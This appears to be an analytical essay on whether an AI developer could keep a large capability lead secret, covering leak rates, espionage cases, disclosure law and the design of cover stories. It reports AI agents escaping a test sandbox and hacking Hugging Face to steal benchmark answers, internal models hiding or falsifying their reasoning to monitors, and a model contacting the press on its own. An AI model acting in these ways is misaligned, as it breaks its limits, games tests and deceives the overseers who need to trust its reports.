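Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a mistake in the version of his formula for groups that shrink over time. The original curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. The results for a constant number of people did not change. A smaller remaining flaw is that φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. Replacing φ with N × p removes that ceiling and makes little difference when few people know.

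### A laboratory of 2,000

If 2,000 people at an AI developer know about a hidden lead, φ is about 0.8% at the NSA rate, and the secret has an even chance of lasting 85 years. At the FBI rate, φ is about 39%, and the secret has an even chance of lasting 1.8 years.

| People who know | Years to even odds, NSA rate | Years to even odds, FBI rate | Chance of exposure within a year, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
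| 50 | 3,390 | 57 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 848 | 14 | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 85 | 1.8 | 32% |

The holder of a lead may not need to keep it secret for years. If the aim is to get through a six-month intelligence explosion, 2,000 people leaking at the FBI rate would have about an 18% chance of revealing the lead in that time.

Bletchley provides a check on the two rates, because its 7,000 staff kept their work secret from the public for roughly 29 years after the war. The chance of a group that size keeping a secret for 29 years is 44% at the NSA rate and less than one in a billion at the FBI rate. So the NSA rate is believable for Bletchley and the FBI rate isn't, even allowing for the many staff who knew only a small part of the work.

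Neither rate measures spying. Historians have identified at least four people at Los Alamos who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If about 2,500 people worked there for two years each, that is 800 spies per million people per year, more than three times the FBI rate. At that rate, a laboratory of 2,000 people would have an 80% chance each year of acquiring at least one new spy.

### Why some people talk

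The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies the idea to Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the NSA's surveillance in 2013. Snowden faced severe punishment but cared more about exposing the surveillance.

Bletchley's staff had very little to gain from talking, and they risked prosecution. Most of them believed in the war and could see that a leak might kill people on their own side. By the time the danger had passed, they were used to keeping quiet. In all three of Grimes's cases, by contrast, insiders thought their employer was doing something wrong. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public.

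People's beliefs can also influence whom they tell. Fuchs was a communist, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Telling a newspaper would not have served either man's purpose well. Someone who thinks a laboratory is about to endanger the world will probably go to a journalist or a regulator, while someone who wants another country to catch up will go to its intelligence service.

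These motives can also change suddenly, which the formula does not allow for. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the corrected formula, treats leaking as memoryless, meaning that the risk does not depend on past events. But in a real company, a frightening test result or a round of dismissals could give dozens of people a reason to talk in the same week.

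Something like that may have happened in November 2026. More than two dozen people, some of them outside the companies, told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought those models safe to release. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

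If twelve of these sources were employees and the two companies had 10,000 staff between them, that one news story would amount to 1,200 leaks per million people, about five times the FBI rate for a whole year. At that rate, a secret shared by 2,000 people would have an even chance of getting out within three and a half months.

However, the sources revealed something the companies had already half admitted, and they could do so anonymously and at little risk. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which accepts that such models exist. The article does not give the models' scores or explain how the companies built them. Insiders at today's laboratories seem quite willing to say that a lead exists, but much less willing to help a rival measure or copy it.

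### Thefts, bugs and accidents

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with start-ups in China. To avoid Google's monitoring, he pasted the text into a notes program, converted it into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. He copied files this way for about a year before anyone noticed.

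Other accusations are between competitors and are harder to judge. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets before starting a job at OpenAI. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026), OpenAI says one of its employees took files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple. Apple says it found no evidence of this.

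In the most striking case so far, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October, the authorities arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

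Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had paid for his family's flights home, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) adds that he allegedly photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox. These allegations are untested, and as of mid-October prosecutors had not accused any government of directing him.

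If the charge is true, it shows a gap in Grimes's formula. The engineer was not allowed to enter the room or attend meetings there, so a count of the people who knew the executives' secrets would have left him out. Limiting a secret to fifty people helps much less if thousands of others can walk past the room where those fifty meet.

OpenAI responded quickly. According to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it had used its own models to understand the device and identify who planted it, and that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Whoever has far better AI than anyone else might also be far better at catching spies.

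Secrets can also leak through carelessness. In March 2026, a draft announcement revealed Claude Mythos because someone had misconfigured Anthropic's publishing system, leaving the draft in a data store that anyone could search. Within a week, the company also accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake involved a disloyal employee, so loyalty and punishment would not have prevented them.

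Secrecy does protect a model from one kind of theft, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model that only its developer's staff can use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers.

### When the model causes the incident

Secret AI work can now be exposed without a human informant. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the other, which did much of the damage, as a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The models were meant to stay in an isolated test environment.

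The agents got out through Artifactory, software that OpenAI ran inside its own network. They had already been using it in May to send one another messages, and in early July they caused it to fail. They then found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that they were trying to cheat by stealing the answers to the test.

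Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents had done it, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. It also revealed that it had an unreleased model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

The attack alone did not prove that such a model existed. The publicly known Claude Mythos Preview had already exploited 157 of the 898 software flaws in the benchmark OpenAI was running, and GPT-5.5 had exploited 120. Barry argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that such tests and expert judgement had led people to expect attacks of this kind from leading models. An observer would therefore have learned only a little about OpenAI's private models from the break-in.

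OpenAI's admission revealed much more. A holder that valued secrecy would have been tempted to stay silent, but that would have been dangerous. Few people want the answers to an AI benchmark, so investigators would have had few suspects. Hugging Face had the logs, the police could have asked for OpenAI's, and the staff who ran the test knew what had happened. A cover-up would also have given those staff the sort of motive that Snowden and Whitehurst had.

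### What the law obliges a developer to reveal

AI laws mostly apply when a company puts a product on the market, which never happens with a hidden model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Yes | Probably, with exceptions |
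| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summaries, every quarter | Confidential risk summaries, every quarter | A general safety framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Duty applies throughout a model's life |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the AI law | Some employees | None | Through the EU's general whistleblower law |

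The American laws come closest to exposing a hidden lead, but a developer could comply with them and still keep its lead secret. The summaries concern catastrophic risk rather than capability, and they go to officials, not the public, without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper note that nobody independently checks what companies report. California does not require developers to register, so its officials may not know whom to ask. The state can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, a small expense for a lead holder earning billions.

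The duty to report incidents is also narrow. California's legal definition of an incident mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI had no duty to report it under that law.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and a company that uses its model to improve the next one could claim to be doing research. The Act's preamble suggests excluding models used for purely internal processes, but adds that the most powerful ones should always be subject to the rules.

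Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They read over twenty American and European laws and proposals and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to cover internal use. A regulator could rely on that interpretation in court, but only after learning that the model existed. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose.

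An employee can reveal a secret lead. California's AI law protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It does not protect a researcher who tells a journalist that the company is two years ahead of everyone else, since being ahead is neither illegal nor, on its face, dangerous. The researcher would have better protection if the company had also lied about its lead.

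American securities law prohibits listed companies from lying to investors, but it does not generally require them to publish everything investors would like to know. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that complete silence is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can be. A listed company with a secret lead could therefore say nothing about its private models, but it could not legally claim that its released model was its best.

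Securities law makes a secret lead harder to hide. A company that sells new shares has to describe its business and its risks, which is why Anthropic told investors how close it was to its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Executives who know a valuable secret cannot legally trade the company's shares on it, so an unexplained ban on staff trading could be a small clue. Companies must also report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, so a company might have to disclose that a spy had stolen its secret model.

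The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in large enough cases. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On a penalty of $200 million, an employee could receive between $20 million and $60 million without their name becoming public. Going public on the stock market therefore makes a company's secrets much more defectible, in Pigden's terms.

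### How a state project escapes

Most of these duties disappear if a government runs the project. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. California's law does not apply where it directly conflicts with a federal contract. Under American securities law, a federal agency can direct a company in writing to keep matters of national security out of its ordinary accounts, and the attorney general can delay the announcement of a cyberattack.

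A government can also punish leaks more severely than a company can. An AI researcher who talks to Axios risks being fired and perhaps sued, while someone who reveals classified information risks years in prison. Anyone who wants to report classified wrongdoing legally must go to an official inspector or to Congress, and the executive may brief only a few members of Congress on the most sensitive programmes.

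The AI Futures Project argues that even company leaders with bad intentions would bring in the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had helped protect it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then discredit the leak, and might avoid consulting outside experts because any of them could also leak.

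However, foreign intelligence services would try harder, and with better spies, to get into a national AI laboratory than into an ordinary company. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Scientists with Fuchs's or Hall's motives may also be easier to recruit when the project is openly national. Government control therefore probably delays discovery by the public more than discovery by a rival state.

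Scher, who studied how countries could check one another's compliance with a ban on advanced AI research, ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects. Such projects may leave little physical evidence, since about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher suggests offering informants and their families asylum, which would matter most in countries where whistleblowers have no legal protection.

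### Fewer people, more agents

If AI does most of the work, fewer people need to know the secret. At the FBI rate, cutting the number who know from 2,000 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of exposure from 32% to about 1%. At the spy rate estimated for Los Alamos, it lowers the yearly chance of a new spy from 80% to 4%.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that AI could monitor every computer in the company and pick out likely whistleblowers among the remaining employees, so that managers could keep them off sensitive work. An AI assistant could also give each employee only the information needed for a task, without explaining the whole project. The few who understood the project would then have trouble convincing anyone. Because people at AI companies often make dramatic claims, outsiders might dismiss a true warning as hype unless it came with documents. A commenter on the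 essay suggested that a company could encourage this skepticism by arranging false leaks.

Replacing people has its own risks. People beyond the first 50 also matter, because somebody has to guard the building, maintain the chips and pay the bills. The researchers who lose their roles would know what the company was working on just before they left, and some would resent being replaced. Each remaining insider would also have access to far more of the secret than an ordinary employee does now, so a spy like Fuchs could do more harm among fifty people than among thousands.

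The AI workers may also leak. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email regulators or the press when it saw evidence of serious wrongdoing, if it had the tools to do so and instructions to act boldly. A holder could try to train that behaviour out, but would have to trust that the training had worked. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a false account of it to satisfy monitors.

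Scher expects automation to both help and hinder anyone trying to detect secret research. AI systems are easier to copy and hide than human experts, but people object less to constant surveillance of machines, so an inspector with access to the laboratory could examine much more.

Accidents are probably the larger problem for the holder. If the 50 people direct agents that carry out a million tasks a year, and one task in ten million ends with an agent breaking into somebody else's system, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is about 10%. That is eight times the chance, at the FBI rate, that one of the 50 people leaks. If the holder expands to ten million tasks a year, the chance of a break-in rises to 63%.

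## Whether a cover story could hide AI-made success

Even if its staff keep quiet and its agents behave, the holder of an AI lead still has to explain why it keeps succeeding. Ultra's cover stories worked because Britain had a believable alternative source, few people knew the truth, Britain's successes were not too regular, and the enemy trusted its own cipher. The holder could often find a believable source for one success, but it would have much more trouble explaining all of them together.

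### Finding the same thing twice

The British sent aircraft to find convoys they already knew about, and American police have done much the same with drug dealers, in a practice called parallel construction. Officials who learn of a crime by secret means discover it again in a way they can admit in court. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* gives an example in which a secret surveillance programme points to a driver in Dallas. A police officer follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, stops it, and later pretends the case began with the stop.

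Some pretences were elaborate. Federal agents knew from wiretaps that a man named Alverez-Tejeda was carrying drugs. They bumped his car from behind, pretended to arrest the other driver for drunkenness, and had somebody "steal" his car while Alverez-Tejeda sat in a police vehicle. According to Reason's *How Cops Hide Surveillance Snooping From Courts*, only Alverez-Tejeda, his girlfriend and the judge who signed the search warrant didn't know about the plot. An appeals court upheld the search in 2007.

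The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) Special Operations Division passed on many of the secret tips. The unit dates to 1994 and has two dozen partner agencies, according to The Week's *The DEA is secretly spying on you, too*. Nancy Gertner, a federal judge from 1994 to 2011, told Reuters she had "never heard of anything like this at all". Yet a senior DEA official told Reuters that the practice was decades old and that agents used it daily.

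Agencies' written instructions exposed the practice. In August 2013 Reuters obtained documents showing that the DEA trained agents to "recreate" the trail of an investigation. The digital rights group EFF quotes Reuters' finding that an IRS manual entry had instructed staff to leave the unit's tips out of affidavits and court files. The IRS had published that entry online in 2005 and 2006, years before the scandal. Techdirt's *Report Shows US Law Enforcement Routinely Engages In Parallel Construction* (2018) adds that the journalist C.J. Ciaramella obtained training materials in 2014 with explicit directions for hiding where intelligence came from.

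The documents exposed the practice but rarely identified the cases in which it was used. Human Rights Watch studied records from 95 cases and concluded that defendants have little chance of finding out whether it was used against them. The drugs really were in the car, and each defendant saw only one traffic stop.

Even someone who added up the stops might have learned little. Suppose police find drugs in one ordinary stop out of fifty. If they make 500 ordinary stops in a year and ten more based on secret tips, and nine of those ten turn up drugs, they find drugs about 19 times. The ordinary rate would give about 10, so the excess is just under three standard deviations.

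A company could treat an AI's discovery the same way. If its secret model has picked out a promising molecule, the company can have its chemists screen 500 molecules that include it. The chemists' work and notebooks would be honest. But the screening takes months, so the company gives up much of its head start. The method is too slow for a trader with minutes to act, and it doesn't work for a result that no ordinary search would have reached.

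If a company can't rediscover its AI's result through ordinary research, it can credit the result to something else. Crediting talented employees is believable until a rival hires them and finds them ordinary. Buying a start-up gives the company real laboratories to credit, but the start-up's engineers know what it could do just before the sale and could expose the story. The company could also claim luck, which requires no forged evidence, but few observers will accept that explanation ten times.

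The best cover story is probably that a weaker public model produced the result, because a rival that fails to reproduce it learns very little. Suppose the public model solves a problem on one attempt in a hundred. A company that made 300 attempts would have had a 95% chance of solving it. A rival that makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of failing every time, even if the company is telling the truth.

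### Ten successes, four excuses

From Ultra, the Allies mostly learned where the enemy was and what it meant to do. Aircraft, radar and spies could all discover the same kinds of facts, so a few cover stories were enough to explain hundreds of attacks. An AI lead can bring successes in unrelated fields, and no single cover story of that kind would explain both a new battery and a new theorem.

Each new cover story also needs people to tell it. If 50 people know about the lead and 20 more in each of ten fields know that their own story is false, 250 people are keeping a secret. At the rate Grimes derived from the FBI scandal, the chance that at least one of them talks in a given year is about 6%, compared with 1% for the original 50. Most of them could expose only one false story, but rivals would then have a reason to check the other nine.

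Suppose a company has ten notable successes in a year and offers one of four explanations for each. The table gives invented figures for how likely a rival thinks each success would have been, with and without a hidden lead.

| Cover story | Successes it has to explain | Chance without a hidden lead | Chance with a hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker public model | A coding tool, cheaper customer service, faster chip software, many software flaws found | 60% each, 13% for all four | 90% each, 66% for all four |
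| Talented staff | A chip design, a theorem, a big contract | 40% each, 6.4% for all three | 80% each, 51% for all three |
| Acquisition | A better battery | 30% | 60% |
| Luck | A very profitable year of trading, a successful drug trial | 25% each, 6.3% for both | 70% each, 49% for both |
| All four stories | All ten | 0.016% | 9.9% |

If the rival starts with a 5% suspicion of a hidden lead, the trading profits alone would raise it to only 13%, and no other single success would raise it further. But if the excuses are independent, their probabilities multiply. Together, the ten successes had about a 1 in 6,400 chance of happening without a hidden lead and a 1 in 10 chance with one, which raises the rival's suspicion to 97%.

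That figure assumes the company tried only these ten projects. Companies announce their successes and say little about their failures, so the rival may not know how many other projects the company attempted. Suppose the company had tried thirty, with the same proportion of each kind, and the rival knows only that at least this many of each kind succeeded. An ordinary company would then do this well 23% of the time, and the rival's suspicion would rise to only 17%. A large technology company already has this cover because everyone assumes it has abandoned dozens of projects. If anyone found out how small Tegmark's Omega Team was, the team could not explain how it had run thirty projects.

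The excuses may also share a cause. The rival might think a company with no great hidden lead has a one-in-five chance of being outstanding, with excellent staff and a model slightly better than its competitors'. Such a company might manage each of the ten successes 70% of the time. Even with only ten projects, the rival would then put the chance of a great hidden lead at 47% instead of 97%. One broad explanation protects the holder of a lead better than ten separate ones. Britain benefited from this when German officers blamed radar for many of their losses at sea.

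A false story can increase suspicion if it fails. Suppose the rival learns that the company lied about where the battery came from, and thinks a company with a great hidden lead is ten times as likely to tell such a lie as one without. The rival's estimate of the chance that the company has such a lead would rise from 47% to 90%. Broad and mostly true explanations carry less of this risk because they contain fewer false details to check.

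### A rival who expects AI to improve

German investigators trusted Enigma so completely that hardly any evidence could have changed their minds. A rival who initially put the chance of a hidden lead at one in 100,000 would raise it to only 0.6% after seeing all ten successes in the table. An AI developer's rivals will not be so trusting, because they expect everyone's models to keep improving.

But the same expectation can also help the holder. Like the Omegas' media company, it can say that it uses AI as everyone does, and the rival then has to work out how good that AI was. A company with a great lead is only about 3.5 times as likely to have all ten successes as an outstanding company with a slight lead. With more attempts and better staff, a model one month ahead could also do much of what a model two years ahead can do in public.

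A holder might therefore do well to admit to a small lead. If the admission persuades the rival that the chance of an outstanding company with a slight lead is three in five instead of one in five, the rival's suspicion of a great lead falls from 47% to 23%. The holder reveals that it is ahead but hides how far. Everything it admits can be true, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was, so no employee has to lie.

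This protection doesn't extend to results that experts thought were decades away, because a slight lead doesn't explain them. It also depends on outsiders being unable to try the model.

### Models under false names

Developers sometimes test unreleased models in public anonymously. In late December 2016, an unknown player called Master began beating top professionals at the board game Go on Asian websites. It played about ten games a day with little rest. Winning nine even contests in a row is three standard deviations above the average result, and Master passed nine wins on its first day.

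Dou's *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (2017), written before Master's owner was revealed, describes almost universal agreement that Master was an AI and a heated debate about whether it was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program. Kotaku Australia (2017) recalls that people doubted Google was responsible, because it had made such a show of the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Other owners were also believable, since Chinese and South Korean scientists had said they were trying to build a program that strong, according to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*.

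The secret lasted six days. According to The Next Web (2017), a Chinese newspaper suggested that Master was AlphaGo, and the DeepMind engineer Aja Huang then confirmed it in a public chatroom. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced it on 4 January. By then Master had won 60 games without a loss.

Anonymous tests of AI models became common in 2026, especially on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. On 20 August it listed a free model called Ox Alpha, whose provider wished to remain anonymous. Users tried to identify the owner from how the model counted tokens, the pieces into which a model cuts text. 量子位's *匿名牛来大模型被扒出智谱血缘，也有人怀疑Cursor拿开源GLM训的* (2026) describes a test in which a passage of mixed Chinese, English, code and emoji came to 68 tokens on two GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and 143 on Ox Alpha.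 The 75 extra tokens would be consistent with a hidden instruction that the provider added to every request, and a test with 25 other prompts also found a fixed gap.

This was strong evidence that Ox Alpha was related to GLM, but weaker evidence about who owned it. Zhipu publishes many of its models, and some people suspected that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had trained Ox Alpha from one of them. Others suspected Google. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that a rival analysis of the tokens pointed to Microsoft, and that by the weekend people had become less sure of every theory.

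Z.ai claimed the model on 26 August and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash. It also released the weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026), so outsiders could check the claim. The best-supported guess had been right, but nobody could be certain of it until then. A provider that cared more about secrecy could have made guessing harder by adding a random number to each token count.

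These episodes are a weak test of secrecy because the owners wanted people to find out eventually. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, argues that anonymity had become a form of marketing. Among the earlier cases it lists, Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha turned out to be early versions of models from Zhipu, Xiaomi and Ant, and Alibaba claimed HappyHorse a few days after it topped a ranking of video generators.

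Ox Alpha was conspicuous. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that the model processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in seven days, twice as many as its nearest competitor. The team behind the programming tool OpenCode announced that the provider had capacity for 100 trillion a day, which made developers wonder who could have so many chips.

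When another anonymous model, Union Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter in September, some users thought it wrote like OpenAI's models and others thought it was GLM. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* quotes a group that ran 157 tests on it and scored it at 87% but still had not guessed the supplier.

A false name hid the owner for a few days but not the model's ability, since anyone could play Master or give Union Alpha a programming task. A developer with a secret lead is already well known, and what it needs to hide is the model's ability. The size of its lead stays uncertain only while nobody outside can use the model, so trying the model on real customers, even anonymously, would let rivals measure the lead.

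### What cover costs

A holder that wants to stay hidden can limit the total suspicion its successes raise. In the table, each success multiplies the rival's odds of a hidden lead by 1.5 if it is credited to the public model, by 2 if it is credited to staff or an acquisition, and by 2.8 if it is credited to luck. If the rival starts with a 5% suspicion, these factors can multiply to 19 before it thinks a lead is more likely than not.

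With a separate excuse for each success, the company can keep the four public-model successes and one more, such as the battery, which leaves the rival's suspicion at 35%. Adding the chip design would raise it to 52%, so the company has to give up half of its ten successes or delay them until public models catch up. It should choose which to keep by value. The year of trading uses about as much of the suspicion budget as two and a half public-model successes, so it is worth including only if it earns more than they would.

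Decoys cost money as well. If the company wanted its rival to see twenty genuine failures alongside the ten successes, and each failure cost $50 million, it would spend $1 billion on looking ordinary. Britain's empty patrols cost much less, because aircraft had to fly reconnaissance over the Mediterranean anyway. The cheapest decoys are activities the holder would have paid for without a lead.

Deliberate failure can defeat the purpose of using the AI. If Master had lost 24 of its 60 games on purpose, it would have won 60%, only about one and a half standard deviations above an even score. But DeepMind wanted to learn how strong the program was, and the professionals might still have noticed moves that no human would play.

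Hiding a larger lead also means giving up more income. A developer that is one month ahead loses almost nothing by limiting itself to what a company one month ahead could do. A developer that is two years ahead must hold back the results its rivals couldn't have produced, which are also the ones that would earn it the most.
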